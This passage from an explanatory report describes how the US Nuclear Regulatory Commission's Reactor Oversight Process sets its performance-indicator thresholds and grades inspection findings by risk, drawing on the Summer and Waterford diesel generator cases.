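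The pilot led to several changes in the indicators and their reporting. The reporting guide explained more clearly how to count unplanned power changes and how to account for time when safety equipment had been broken without anyone noticing. Licensees got 21 days to report instead of 14. The staff dropped the indicator for containment leakage because of doubts about whether it was meaningful.

The pilot was a much weaker test of whether the process could detect declining safety at a plant. The NRC carried out only two supplemental inspections, each in response to a single White result. It had not finished its procedures for responding to events and for overseeing plants in long shutdowns. In a survey, NRC regional staff disagreed about whether the new process would reveal declining safety before margins had shrunk significantly. Travers attributed the doubts partly to a lack of experience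 with problem plants, which the pilot had not provided, and expected the doubts to fade.

An independent panel also evaluated the pilot. Its members came from the NRC, NEI, the licensees of pilot plants, the Illinois Department of Nuclear Safety and the Union of Concerned Scientists. David Lochbaum, who represented the Union of Concerned Scientists before the Commission, had long criticized the NRC, but in *Statement of David Lochbaum, Union of Concerned Scientists* he commended the staff for SECY-99-007 and called its recommendations "comprehensive and thorough".

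The panel used 19 criteria and could not reach a conclusion on several of them. It still supported going ahead, but wanted the staff to fix some problems first. The staff needed a procedure for handling inaccurate indicator data and another for the rare cases in which the NRC departed from the Action Matrix. They also had to make sure that the thresholds for grading different kinds of findings were consistent in their effect on safety.

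### Approval and start

The commissioners unanimously approved the new process for use at operating plants and ended SALP for good. Their comments in the NRC's *Commission Voting Record* (2000) show that they considered the process unfinished. Richard Meserve, by then the chairman, wanted indicators that would give earlier warning of decline. Diaz cautioned the staff against taking every number from a risk model literally.

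Commissioners also worried that the NRC would slip back into unpredictable judgments. Merrifield thought the staff's plan to depart from the Action Matrix whenever they saw fit left the process "vulnerable to rationalization". He wanted the staff to inform the Commission each time. Diaz wanted the executive director to approve every departure in advance.

The commissioners disagreed about what inspectors should write about cross-cutting issues, such as poor human performance, when a plant had not crossed any threshold. Meserve accepted the staff's plan to allow written observations, because the new process might otherwise miss a dangerous trend. Diaz feared that this would let subjectivity "creep back" into oversight. Edward McGaffigan opposed using such issues in assessments until the Commission had endorsed a method.

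On March 13, less than three weeks before the planned start, NEI asked the NRC to stop counting manual scrams, because an operator might hesitate to shut down a reactor if doing so made the plant's indicator worse. Merrifield had been asking licensees and public interest groups about this for a year and had not heard the concern before. The commissioners kept manual scrams in the indicator for the start and asked the staff to review the question quickly.

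On April 2, 2000, the NRC began using the Reactor Oversight Process at every operating nuclear power plant except D.C. Cook in Michigan, which was in an extended shutdown and would join later.

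## The performance indicators and how their thresholds were set

The performance indicators that licensees send the NRC each quarter are counts, rates and percentages. Reporting is voluntary, but the NRC's *Voluntary Submission of Performance Indicator Data* (2000) stated that using the data should reduce licensees' overall regulatory burden. The NRC's *Performance Indicator Guidance* refers licensees to NEI's *Regulatory Assessment Performance Indicator Guideline* (2013) for the definitions. NEI publishes the guideline but writes it with the NRC.

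### The current indicators

The NRC's *Technical Basis for Performance Indicators* (2024) gives the reasons for each indicator and threshold. The following set has been in use since January 2025.

| Cornerstone | Indicator | White | Yellow | Red |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initiating events | Unplanned scrams per 7,000 critical hours | Above 3 | Above 6 | Above 25 |
| Initiating events | Unplanned scrams with complications in a year | Above 1 | None | None |
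| Initiating events | Unplanned power changes per 7,000 critical hours | Above 6 | None | None |
| Mitigating systems | Safety system functional failures in a year | Above 5 or 6, by reactor type | None | None |
| Mitigating systems | Mitigating System Performance Index, for each of five systems | Above 10⁻⁶ | Above 10⁻⁵ | Above 10⁻⁴ |
| Barrier integrity | Radioactivity of the cooling water, as a share of the license limit | Above 50% | Above 100% | None |
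| Barrier integrity | Identified leakage of cooling water, as a share of the license limit | Above 50% | Above 100% | None |
| Emergency preparedness | Success rate in drills, exercises and real events over two years | Below 90% | Below 70% | None |
| Emergency preparedness | Share of key emergency staff who took part in one over two years | Below 80% | Below 60% | None |
| Emergency preparedness | Long losses of emergency facilities or equipment in a quarter | 1 or more | 3 or more | None |
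| Occupational radiation safety | Lapses in controlling high-radiation areas and doses in a year | Above 2 | Above 5 | None |
| Public radiation safety | Releases above set dose levels in a year | Above 1 | Above 3 | None |
| Security | Security equipment index | Above 0.08 | None | None |

A scram is "complicated" if the operators also have to deal with other trouble, such as the loss of feedwater or of power to emergency equipment. An unplanned power change is a change of more than 20 percent of full power that begins within 72 hours of finding a problem, so a licensee that can wait longer does not have to count the change. A safety system functional failure is an event or condition that by itself prevented, or could have prevented, a safety system from doing its job. The indicator for these failures turns White above 6 failures at boiling water reactors, which make steam inside the reactor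 vessel, and above 5 at pressurized water reactors, which make it in separate steam generators.

The drill indicator covers classifying the emergency, notifying the authorities outside the plant, and recommending steps to protect the public. The newest indicator, for emergency facilities and equipment, counts losses of an emergency function that last more than 168 hours without a substitute. It replaced an indicator of how reliably the sirens around a plant worked because the NRC expects local authorities to switch to a federal public alert system, and plants without sirens would have no data to report.

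The NRC withholds the details of security results to avoid helping an attacker, and discloses only whether an indicator is Green or worse.

Only the scram rate and the Mitigating System Performance Index have a Red threshold. For radiation and emergency preparedness, the NRC found no risk basis for setting a value at which a plant should shut down. A plant that exceeded its license limits on radioactivity or leakage would have to shut down soon anyway.

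### Calculating the scram rate

The scram indicator is a rate over the last four quarters:

value = unplanned scrams × 7,000 ÷ critical hours

A critical hour is one in which the reactor sustains a chain reaction. The factor of 7,000 represents a year of operation at 80 percent of capacity. The count still includes manual scrams, although NEI objected.

Suppose a reactor was critical for 8,000 hours. Three scrams give a value of 2.6, which is Green, and four give 3.5, which is White. Six scrams give 5.3, which is still White, and seven give 6.1, which is Yellow. The indicator does not turn Red until the 29th scram, when the value is 25.4.

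The fewer hours a reactor runs, the fewer scrams it takes to cross a threshold. Three scrams are enough for White if the reactor ran for 6,000 hours. A reactor that ran all 8,760 hours of the year would need eight scrams to reach Yellow.

### Where Green ends

The NRC put the line between Green and White where a plant would start to stand out from the rest of the industry. For scrams and the original indicators of equipment downtime, NEI supplied charts of the highest value each plant had recorded. The staff picked a value, rounded to at most two significant figures, that about 95 percent of the plants had stayed below. They also considered the average plus two standard deviations, but a few very poor plants could have raised that figure and loosened the threshold for everyone.

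For scrams, Travers reported that the vast majority of plants had consistently stayed below three a year over the previous three years. A separate study covering 1987 to 1995 found an average of 2.1 per reactor-year. The staff set the threshold for White at 3. Licensees had assumed an average of 7.4 scrams a year in their earlier risk studies, so a plant could turn White with fewer scrams than its own licensee had assumed. A White scram indicator therefore shows that a plant has unusually many scrams, but the added risk may be small.

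Scrams are also rare enough that chance can noticeably affect a plant's yearly count. If they occur at random, a plant that averages one a year has about a 2 percent probability of four or more in any given year. If its true rate doubled, the probability would still be only about 14 percent. The threshold therefore seldom flags a typical plant by mistake, but a plant could become noticeably worse and stay Green for years.

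The staff used a looser statistical test for power changes and safety system functional failures. They set each threshold one standard deviation above the industry average for July 1995 to June 1997. If the plants' values followed a normal distribution, about 16 percent of plants would exceed it.

In January 2000 every licensee submitted historical data, which NEI's *Regulatory Assessment Performance Indicator Guideline* (2001) describes as a "best effort". After reviewing the data, the NRC lowered the threshold for power changes from 8 to 6 and raised the threshold for safety system functional failures at boiling water reactors from 5 to 6.

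The indicator for complicated scrams replaced one in 2007 that counted scrams in which the plant lost its normal means of removing heat. Licensees had raised many questions about the old definition. The NRC again aimed for a threshold that would put about 5 percent of plants in White. It also checked the new definition against events from 2003 to mid-2006 that it had considered significant, and the definition covered every scram with enough information to assess. But the indicator turns White only after two complicated scrams within a year, so a single one leaves it Green however serious it is. In a 2026 white paper, NEI proposed retiring the indicator, partly because it duplicates other oversight.

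### Linking thresholds to core damage

Yellow begins at an increase of 10⁻⁵ in core damage frequency, a figure the staff took from NRC guidance on changes to a plant's license. Under that guidance, the agency could accept an increase of between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁵ after review, but not a larger one. The guidance dealt with permanent changes, and the staff reasoned that a decline in performance would also be permanent if nobody corrected it. No regulation put a number on unacceptable risk. The staff set the Red threshold at 10⁻⁴ because they thought truly unacceptable performance would correspond to an increase well above 10⁻⁵.

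To convert these increases into scrams, analysts raised the frequency of scrams in risk models until core damage frequency rose by the required amount. They used seven simplified NRC models and six licensee models, and NEI supplied results from twelve more. In their own calculations, the NRC's analysts left rare and dangerous events, such as pipe breaks and losses of outside power, at their normal frequency, because raising those too would have exaggerated the risk from ordinary scrams. Some of the results in Travers were as follows.

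| Plant | Scrams a year that add 10⁻⁵ | Scrams a year that add 10⁻⁴ |
|---|---|---|
| Palo Verde | 5 | Below 30 |
| San Onofre | 6.4 | About 50 |
| Brunswick (NRC model) | 7.3 | Above 50 |
| Perry | 9 | Above 50 |
| Kewaunee | Above 10 | About 35 |
| Surry | Above 10 | Above 100 |

The staff set the Yellow threshold at 6, near the low end of these results, and the Red threshold at 25, the level Dicus had criticized.

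The same number of scrams adds different amounts of risk at different plants. Seven a year would add more than 10⁻⁵ to the risk at San Onofre, but even ten would not at Surry. NEI raised the frequency of nearly all initiating events in its analysis of twelve plants, and its results ranged from 4.5 to 70 scrams.

The models use a long-run average scram rate, but the indicator counts the scrams in one year, and a plant with seven scrams in a bad year may average four. The staff did not account for this difference when they set the Yellow threshold. They considered this somewhat conservative, because it makes the NRC more likely to respond too early than too late.

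The staff also calculated what would happen if several indicators worsened together. With every modeled indicator at its White threshold, core damage frequency rose by about 9 × 10⁻⁷ at Brunswick and 3 × 10⁻⁷ at Surry. With all of them at their Yellow thresholds, it rose by 1.4 to 2.1 × 10⁻⁵ at Brunswick and by just under 10⁻⁵ at Surry. Travers concluded that the NRC should treat two or more White indicators as more significant than one.

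### Where risk models gave no answer

In some models, large changes in an indicator hardly affected the calculated risk. At boiling water reactors, this was true of downtime in the residual heat removal system, which removes leftover heat after a shutdown, because the risk came mainly from failures with a shared cause and from operators failing to start the system. The staff used the technical specifications instead to set the Yellow threshold at 5 percent downtime, which they equated with about two seven-day outages a year.

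The thresholds for barrier integrity come directly from the license limits in a plant's technical specifications. An indicator turns White at half the limit for radioactivity or leakage and Yellow at the limit itself. Plants normally run far below these limits.

For worker radiation safety, the staff had data from 28 sites, which averaged about 1.3 lapses over three years. The staff estimated that 95 percent of sites would have no more than five in that time, and a panel of NRC and industry experts agreed to set the White threshold just above five. The panel got the Yellow threshold by doubling the White one. In 2000, the NRC switched to counting lapses over one year and lowered both thresholds.

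The NRC staff had no usable data on participation in emergency drills. They proposed a threshold of 80 percent, which the industry accepted, although some NRC inspectors thought it was too lenient to be meaningful. The thresholds for emergency facilities and equipment are also based on professional judgment.

### The Mitigating System Performance Index

At first, the NRC measured safety equipment by the percentage of time it was unavailable over three years. The White threshold for emergency generators was 2.5 percent. Yellow began at 5 percent for plants with two generators and at 10 percent for plants with more. In 1999, the NRC raised the White threshold to 3.8 percent because some licenses allowed a generator to be out of service for two weeks, or 3.8 percent of a year. The NRC returned the threshold to 2.5 percent a year later, after seeing the historical data.

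Many plants shared the same thresholds, which matched the risk poorly at some of them. In a licensee's model of Brunswick, generator unavailability had to reach 38 percent before core damage frequency rose by 10⁻⁵. At one of NEI's unnamed plants, a rise in unavailability from 1.9 to 2.2 percent produced the same increase. That plant could therefore have reached the level of risk meant for Yellow while its indicator was still Green.

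Palo Verde was another difficult case because it lacks a backup cooling method that many similar plants have. If the pumps that supply the steam generators in an emergency fail, operators at those plants can cool the reactor by injecting water into the reactor system and letting steam out through valves. Travers wrote that Palo Verde needed a considerably lower threshold for these pumps. The NRC's *Technical Basis for Performance Indicators* (2007) acknowledged that a detailed model of each plant would reflect risk better than generic thresholds.

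The old indicators also combined planned downtime with failures. When equipment failed a test and nobody knew how long it had been broken, the licensee could assume that it had failed halfway through the time since its last successful test, and count the hours from that point as downtime. Suppose a test done every 18 months found a fault in one of a plant's two generators. The licensee would add nine months of downtime, or 25 percent of the three-year period, to that generator's record. That single failed test would bring the average for the two generators to at least 12.5 percent, above the Red threshold of 10 percent.

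From January 2002, licensees left the hours from such failures out of the indicator, and the NRC graded the failures as inspection findings instead. This avoided the exaggeration, but the indicator no longer measured how often equipment failed to start. In a May 2002 briefing, NRC staff described a pilot program to develop a replacement.

In April 2006 the NRC and the industry adopted the Mitigating System Performance Index. Each reactor has a separate index for five systems: emergency power, high-pressure injection, heat removal, residual heat removal and cooling water. The NRC defines the index as the change in a simplified estimate of core damage frequency that results from differences between the system's record over the last twelve quarters and baseline values for the industry. In simplified form, it is

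index = sum of B × (U − U₀) + sum of B × (R − R₀)

The first sum covers the system's trains, which are parallel sets of equipment that can each do the same job. U is the fraction of time a train was out of service, and U₀ is its baseline. The second sum covers individual components such as pumps and generators. R is a component's estimated chance of failing when needed, and R₀ is its baseline. The weight B comes from the plant's own risk model and equals the increase in core damage frequency if that train or component never worked.

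In an invented example, permanently losing one generator train would add 10⁻⁴ per year to a plant's modeled core damage frequency. The train was out of service 1.6 percent of the time, compared with a baseline of 1.0 percent, which adds 10⁻⁴ × 0.006 = 6 × 10⁻⁷. The generator's estimated chance of failure was 2.5 percent, compared with a baseline of 2.0 percent, which adds 5 × 10⁻⁷ if the same weight of 10⁻⁴ applies. The total is 1.1 × 10⁻⁶, which is White. At a plant with more generators, the weight might be only 10⁻⁵, and the same record would total 1.1 × 10⁻⁷, well within Green.

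The index solved the problem of the single failed test, because one failure changes an estimated probability without adding months of assumed downtime. It also puts downtime and failures on the same scale, so a licensee that takes a pump out of service for maintenance can offset some of the downtime's effect on the index if the pump becomes more reliable. Because the risk model gives little weight to some equipment, a system turns White if its components exceed a separate limit on failures, even if the index is below 10⁻⁶.

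The disadvantage is that the index depends on the accuracy of the plant's risk model, so if the model underestimates how much a pump matters, the index will too. The index is also much harder for an outsider to check than a percentage of hours.

### The drill threshold

The statistical calculation behind the 90 percent threshold for emergency drills was wrong. The staff used inspection reports on emergency exercises from 1994 to 1997. They estimated that each exercise gave the plant's team ten opportunities to classify an emergency, notify the authorities or recommend protective action. If inspectors had reported no problem, the staff assumed that the team had succeeded. This gave 1,410 opportunities and 51 failures, a success rate of 96.4 percent.

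The staff then took the square root of the average success rate as its standard deviation, and got 9.7 percentage points. They subtracted this from 96 percent to get about 87 percent, which they rounded up to 90. For Yellow, they subtracted three standard deviations to get about 67 percent, which they rounded up to 70. The NRC concedes that this "may not be a mathematically rigorous use of the standard deviation".

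Using the square root of the success rate as its standard deviation has no mathematical justification, because the result depends on whether the rate is written as a percentage or a fraction. The square root of 96 is about 9.8, but if the staff had written the rate as 0.96, the square root would have been about 0.98, or 98 percentage points.

For a series of independent successes and failures, the correct formula is the binomial one, which also depends on the number of opportunities. The NRC expected about 60 a year at a plant with one reactor, or 120 over the two years that the indicator covers:

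√(0.964 × 0.036 ÷ 120) ≈ 0.017

The standard deviation is therefore about 1.7 percentage points, less than a fifth of the staff's figure. One standard deviation below the average is 94.7 percent, and two is 93 percent. The actual threshold is nearly four standard deviations below the average.

The difference matters for how well the indicator can detect a weak emergency team. The following chances assume 120 independent opportunities.

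| White threshold | Chance of White at the average failure rate | Chance of White at twice that rate |
|---|---|---|
| Below 90% | 0.04% | 9% |
| Below 93% | 3% | 51% |

With the NRC's threshold, false alarms are very rare, but a site that fails twice as often as average would usually stay Green. The staff rounded 87 up to 90 to be cautious, but a correct calculation would have given a stricter threshold.

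Opportunities within one drill are not fully independent, because the same people carry them out and an early mistake can lead to others, so the true standard deviation is larger than 1.7 points. The NRC assumed that a drill has at most eight opportunities. Even if all eight always succeeded or failed together, the standard deviation would be only about 5 points.

The test of the indicator on past data was also weak. Travers reported that 9 of 70 plants had fallen below 90 percent at some point between 1994 and 1997, including Cooper and Three Mile Island, where the NRC knew of weaknesses. But the data covered about two exercises per plant, and two failures in ten opportunities would put a plant at 80 percent. If all 70 plants had been equally good, about seven would have fallen below the threshold by chance. The indicator gave no warning at Clinton, where the NRC identified many emergency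 preparedness concerns in 1998.

The success rate also does not show how many people can do the work. A licensee could reach 90 percent with one well-rehearsed team, so the staff added the participation indicator. The NRC decided to let licensees run extra drills to raise their success rate because it wanted them to practice.

### Testing the indicators on known plants

The NRC also tested the indicators for the first three cornerstones on 17 reactors that its senior managers had already judged. The managers had rated three superior and four average, sent trending letters about another four, and put the other six on the watch list. NEI had done a similar analysis of 16 reactors, which it identified only by letter. The table combines the two groups and shows how many reactors left Green at least once, mostly between 1993 and 1997.

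| Indicator | Superior | Average | Declining | Watch list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety system failures | 0 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 4 of 7 | 14 of 14 |
| Unplanned power changes | 1 of 6 | 1 of 6 | 2 of 7 | 6 of 14 |
| Unplanned scrams | 0 of 6 | 1 of 6 | 3 of 7 | 5 of 14 |
| Safety system unavailability | 0 of 6 | 5 of 6 | 2 of 7 | 4 of 13 |

The NRC concluded that the indicators as a set could generally distinguish poor plants from superior ones but were less effective for plants in between. The indicators for safety system failures and power changes agreed best with the managers' past judgments. The unavailability indicator agreed poorly, with average plants leaving Green more often than watch-list plants did. Travers suspected that plants had reported the data inconsistently. The radioactivity and leakage indicators barely distinguished the groups.

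The perfect score for safety system failures is weaker evidence than it looks, partly because the senior managers had seen counts of these failures when they drew up the watch list. Some plants may also have reported more failures because the NRC was already looking at them closely. Travers acknowledged that the test assumed the managers had identified the right plants at the right time, which the Arthur Andersen study had given reasons to doubt.

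The indicators were worse at giving early warning. In the year before they went on the watch list, only 6 of the 14 plants had a White indicator for safety system failures, and 3 had one for power changes. None had any other White indicator.

Travers also tried different thresholds. Lowering the threshold for safety system failures from 5 to 3 would have flagged 12 of the 14 plants a year ahead. Only one more reactor would have turned White at any point in the whole period, making 21 of the 33 instead of 20. The staff wrote that they would have to adjust the thresholds to match the managers' decisions better, but the NRC left this threshold at 5 for pressurized water reactors and later raised it for boiling water reactors.

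In a further test, which did not depend on the managers' opinions, the staff looked at 11 events from 1995 to 1997 that had each raised the chance of core damage above 1 in 100,000. These are examples of accident sequence precursors, events or conditions that bring a plant measurably closer to core damage. Only four of the 11 events had a White indicator in the previous year. In three of those, the only White indicator was power changes. In the fourth, at Comanche Peak in Texas, both scrams and power changes had been White, but the system that was unavailable during the event had a Green indicator.

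The staff also compared the radiation indicators with their own and NEI's opinions of particular sites. The indicator for worker safety was White at five of nine poor performers, and the one for public safety at four of eleven. Neither was White at any of the good performers, so a White was stronger evidence of poor performance than a Green was of good performance.

### What the indicators do not measure

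The NRC has no indicator for design faults and relies on its inspectors to find them. For example, an emergency pump can start at every test and still be too small for the accident it is meant to handle.

No indicator directly measures how well a licensee finds and fixes its problems. For emergency preparedness, the staff considered counting corrective actions completed on time but rejected the idea because plants recorded their actions differently and had no common definition of "on time". They also rejected counting training sessions, since holding a session does not show that anyone learned from it.

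The NRC has no indicator for how safely a plant manages its reactor during a shutdown, although NEI's first proposal included one. It has also had no indicator for the containment since it dropped the one for leakage. Plants measured this leakage in different ways, some before repairs and some only afterward, and got meaningful results only during outages.

The remaining indicator for the reactor cooling system is narrower than the staff first intended. Travers's proposal counted both identified leakage, which comes from known sources, and unidentified leakage, which could come from an undiscovered crack, but the current indicator counts only identified leakage. Travers also suggested two future indicators that are not in the current set. One would have tracked how often leaks occurred in the pipes and vessels that contain the cooling water, and the other how many inspections of the metal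 found flaws that needed further evaluation.

In 2025 NRC staff planned a comprehensive review of the indicators. They began their wider review of the oversight process with the indicators, according to a February 2026 staff paper. In comments on that paper, one commissioner called it a "missed opportunity" that the agency had dropped the comprehensive approach in favor of the paper's recommendations.

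## How inspection findings are graded by risk

Inspectors look for many of the problems that the indicators miss. The NRC must give each finding a color before using it in the Action Matrix. It assigns the color through the significance determination process, a series of questions that, for the most serious equipment problems, leads to a calculation of the change in core damage frequency (ΔCDF). A cracked fuel pipe at the Virgil C. Summer plant in South Carolina went through the whole process in 2022 and 2023.

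### From a leak to a finding

On November 2, 2022, operators at the Summer nuclear plant were running a 24-hour test of one of its two emergency diesel generators. According to the NRC's *Virgil C. Summer Nuclear Station* (2023), a small leak appeared in a fuel pipe and grew until the operators stopped the engine after about six hours. A crack had spread 140 degrees around the pipe. Engineers concluded that the generator probably could not have run for the full 24 hours.

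Inspectors first ask whether there was a performance deficiency, meaning that the licensee failed to meet a requirement or one of its own standards and could reasonably have foreseen and prevented the problem. If a component cracks, for example, the NRC's *Technical Basis for Significance Determination Process* (2021) calls the crack a "degraded condition", and the deficiency is whatever the licensee did or failed to do that caused it. If equipment breaks even though the licensee did everything properly, the NRC treats the failure as part of the plant's normal risk and gives it no color.

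At the Summer plant, fuel pipes or fittings on the generators had already cracked in 2003, 2014 and 2020. Each time, the licensee replaced the broken part and watched for further leaks. Its own evaluations had blamed knocks and strain during maintenance, so the inspectors concluded that it had enough information to see that the threaded pipes were vulnerable. The deficiency was the licensee's failure to identify and correct this weakness.

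The inspectors then decide whether the deficiency is more than minor. They leave minor ones out of inspection reports. The NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of NRC's Significance Determination Process for Reactor Safety* (2016) quotes two of the screening questions: whether the deficiency could lead to a more significant safety concern, and whether it adversely affected the objective of a cornerstone. The generator's failure affected the mitigating systems cornerstone, so the deficiency was more than minor and became a finding.

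The cornerstone determines which questions come next. These are meant to quickly identify the findings that the NRC can confidently call Green. In 2015, only 17 findings at all US plants ended up above Green. The Summer finding did not pass this screen because one of the two generators had been unable to function for longer than the technical specifications allowed, so it went to a senior reactor analyst for a detailed risk evaluation. Senior reactor analysts are experienced inspectors with 18 to 24 months of training in risk analysis.

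### From days to a color

The analyst compares the plant's core damage frequency with and without the fault, and scales the difference by how long the fault lasted:

ΔCDF = (CDF with the fault − normal CDF) × fraction of the year with the fault

The NRC's guidance reaches this result by taking a weighted average of the two frequencies over the year. The printed formula gives both the same weight, which must be a misprint, since the normal frequency applies to the rest of the year. A finding is White above 10⁻⁶, Yellow above 10⁻⁵ and Red above 10⁻⁴.

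Suppose a plant normally has a core damage frequency of 5 × 10⁻⁵ per year, which rises to 1.5 × 10⁻⁴ when one generator cannot run. If poor maintenance disables the generator for 30 days, then

ΔCDF = (1.5 × 10⁻⁴ − 5 × 10⁻⁵) × 30 ÷ 365 ≈ 8.2 × 10⁻⁶

and the finding is White. The next table shows other durations, and a second invented plant that has more backup power, where losing a generator matters a tenth as much.

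| Days out of service | First plant | Plant with more backup |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8.2 × 10⁻⁷, Green | 8.2 × 10⁻⁸, Green |
| 30 | 8.2 × 10⁻⁶, White | 8.2 × 10⁻⁷, Green |
| 162 | 4.4 × 10⁻⁵, Yellow | 4.4 × 10⁻⁶, White |

A finding's color depends on how much the deficiency raised the risk, so two licensees that neglect their generators equally can receive findings of different colors. This also makes trends in findings harder to interpret. *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program* (King, 2026) attributes much of the fall in Greater-than-Green findings since 2015 to plant modifications that made any given equipment failure less dangerous. If so, that part of the fall came from better equipment and is little evidence of how carefully licensees work.

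At Summer, nobody knew when the crack had begun. The analyst assumed it grew only while the engine was running, and counted back through past test runs until they added up to 24 hours of operation. This gave a period of 162 days, from late May to November. In an emergency, the generator could still have run for 19 hours in early June, but only nine by October. The analyst calculated the added risk separately for each of the six periods between runs and got a total of 2.92 × 10⁻⁵, which is Yellow.

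About 96 percent of that came from fires that could cut the plant's normal power supply. In the worst sequences, the second generator also failed, operators could not connect a backup line from the switchyard of a nearby hydroelectric station, and they lost control of a steam-driven pump once its batteries ran down.

The calculation is different when a deficiency causes an event such as a scram or a loss of outside power. Since the event has happened, the analyst sets its frequency to one and estimates the chance that it would have led to core damage. Suppose a plant has a 0.0030 chance of losing emergency power and, for illustration, a one-in-twenty chance that its last defenses then fail. If a maintenance error cut off the outside power, the chance of core damage would be 1.5 × 10⁻⁴, and the finding would be Red even if the crew restored power within the hour.

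### One finding at a time

The NRC grades each finding separately. If two unrelated deficiencies overlap, the analyst assesses each as though the other did not exist and assumes an average level of planned maintenance elsewhere in the plant. The aim is to grade the licensee's performance regardless of what else happened to be broken at the time. But when a single deficiency damages several pieces of equipment, the analyst assesses the damage together.

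This rule is fair when the other fault was random, but much less so when the licensee caused both. Suppose separate deficiencies disable both of a plant's generators for the same week. The plant loses outside power an average of 0.0236 times a year, a generator with no deficiency fails 3 percent of the time, and the last defenses fail 5 percent of the time. Graded separately, each finding increases risk by less than 7 × 10⁻⁷, which is Green. The actual increase in risk with both generators out is about 2.3 × 10⁻⁵, which would be Yellow.

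The NRC expects the Action Matrix to add up separate findings, but Green findings do not change a plant's level of oversight, so the findings in this example would add nothing. Managers could still depart from the Action Matrix if they thought the prescribed response was wrong.

### Contesting a preliminary color

A panel of NRC managers reviews the analyst's work and decides the color. If the color is above Green, the NRC sends the licensee a preliminary decision and the reasons for it. The licensee has 40 days to ask for a regulatory conference, which the public may observe, or reply in writing. If it does neither, it loses the right to appeal. The staff must consider what the licensee submits, but under their guidance they alone decide the result, and these exchanges are not negotiations.

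Dominion Energy, the plant's operator, had to bring the risk estimate down by about two-thirds to change Summer's finding from Yellow to White. The NRC's analyst had already recalculated the risk under four other sets of assumptions, with results ranging from 3.2 to 5.8 × 10⁻⁵. All four results were Yellow, but they were also higher than the original estimate, so they did little to test whether that estimate was too high. Dominion's own early estimates had also been in the Yellow range.

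*Regulatory Conference Supporting Documentation* (Carr, 2023) gave the NRC a new analysis by a consulting firm. Some of its assumptions were less favorable to Dominion than the NRC's. It put the exposure at 169 days and assumed that the generator would fail after six hours. Its main change was to credit portable pumps and generators, which US plants bought after Fukushima. The NRC's analyst had included some of this equipment, but it made little difference because in the worst sequences the steam-driven pump failed early and the crew had no time to set anything up. Dominion argued that the crew would have time if the generator ran for six hours before failing.

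The consultants' scope also included "refinements to reduce the calculated conditional increase in risk". For example, they walked through the turbine building, checked drawings, and removed dozens of the model's assumptions that a fire would damage particular cables or equipment. These changes applied only to this dispute and did not update the plant's regular fire model. Each correction may well have been right, but a licensee facing a Yellow finding has a strong incentive to look for errors that overstate the risk and very little to look for errors that understate it.

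In December 2023 the NRC finalized the finding as White. According to Newsday (2023), it did so after Dominion showed that the generator could still run for six hours in an emergency. The color depended on what a crew could have done after the generator stopped, and nobody had changed their mind about the pipe or Dominion's neglect of it.

Other assumptions can matter just as much. The NRC gave Dominion no credit for the chance that workers would repair the pipe during an emergency. If they had an even chance of doing so in time, the estimate would fall by about half. Common-cause failure can raise the estimate. When one of two similar generators breaks down, analysts assume a higher chance that the other will fail for the same reason. If that chance doubles, so does the risk from every accident sequence in which both fail. The second generator at Summer gave good reason for concern, since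 it had the same kind of piping and one of its pipes had cracked in 2014.

Entergy, which owns the Waterford plant in Louisiana, disagreed with the NRC about how long a diesel generator there had been unreliable. In October 2024 the generator tripped less than three hours into a 24-hour run, after a screw worked loose and disconnected its fuel linkage. Entergy accepted that its maintenance instructions were inadequate but contested the White finding. Sullivan (2025), in *Reply to a Notice of Violation, EAF-RIV-2025-0090*, argued that the screw lost some tension each time the engine shut down and lost the last of it on October 7. The generator would then have been unreliable for only 3.53 days. The NRC counted from when the generator had completed 24 hours of running after maintenance in January 2024.

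Entergy supported its case with laboratory tests. About ten simulated shutdowns, roughly the number since January, reproduced the wear on the linkage. In two of twelve further trials, a screw with no tension came out completely, after about 10 and 42 minutes. The NRC replied that this explanation was plausible but not necessarily the most likely, because most of the screws had stayed in and the test rig differed from the real engine. The tests show that a loose screw can come out quickly, but they are weaker evidence that the engine's screw was still tight on October 6.

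Both sides could cite the same guidance. Under it, the staff do not need to prove their assumptions, but they should not choose pessimistic ones merely because the facts are uncertain. Entergy did not appeal.

Outsiders are poorly placed to judge such disputes because the NRC has restricted public access to its plant risk models since September 11, 2001. The agency acknowledges that this has reduced the public's ability to discuss the models. In practice, the licensee is best equipped to challenge a preliminary color.

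### Findings that no risk model covers

NRC staff grade emergency planning findings by the part of the plan involved, rather than by calculating core damage frequency. The NRC's *Technical Basis for the Emergency Preparedness Significance Determination Process* (2026) explains that a plant uses its emergency plan only once an emergency has happened, so the chance of an accident does not affect how much a flaw in the plan matters. NRC regulations contain 16 planning standards, and the staff treat six as most important to risk: classifying the emergency, notifying the authorities, assessing releases, recommending protective action, staffing, and emergency facilities.

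A licensee's failure to carry out its emergency plan in a real emergency generally receives a higher grade than a flaw that inspectors find at other times, and the grade rises with the seriousness of the emergency. Violations unrelated to any planning standard cannot be graded above Green. If a licensee notices a weakness in its own drill and enters it in its corrective action program, the NRC normally does not count it as a finding, which gives licensees less reason to overlook their own mistakes.

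For radiation safety, too, the staff rely largely on expert judgment, written into procedures. At Palisades in Michigan, inspectors found that the licensee had not assessed the internal radiation dose of several people who worked in areas with elevated airborne radioactivity. *Palisades Nuclear Plant* (Ziolkowski, 2026) reported this as a Green finding, along with another about work in areas contaminated with alpha emitters.

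Security has its own grading procedures, including one for cyber security. Thresholds based on judgment are easier to change than those tied to a risk estimate. King acknowledged that Greater-than-Green findings declined partly because the NRC re-evaluated its security thresholds. In October 2025, the staff proposed a further revision of the security procedure.

### Does White mean the same for findings and indicators?

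The NRC uses the same colors for findings and indicators so that it can treat them as equivalent measures of performance. This is reasonable for equipment covered by the Mitigating System Performance Index, because the NRC grades both the index and the findings against the same thresholds for change in core damage frequency (ΔCDF).

A White scram indicator does not represent the same added risk as a White inspection finding, because its threshold marks plants whose scram rate is unusual for the industry. In the staff's calculations for Brunswick and Surry, core damage frequency rose by less than 10⁻⁶ per year even with every modeled indicator at its White threshold. A finding must reach 10⁻⁶ per year to be White, so a single White finding represents more risk than all of those indicators together. The two scales are closer at Yellow because the staff used risk models to set the Yellow threshold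 for scrams.

A Green indicator means that performance is within the normal range, while a Green finding means that the licensee did something wrong. In emergency planning, radiation and security, neither White indicators nor White findings are based on a calculated risk. Using industry norms makes the NRC respond early to an unusual plant, which is sensible, but it does not make an indicator and a finding of the same color equal in risk.

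### Audits of speed and consistency

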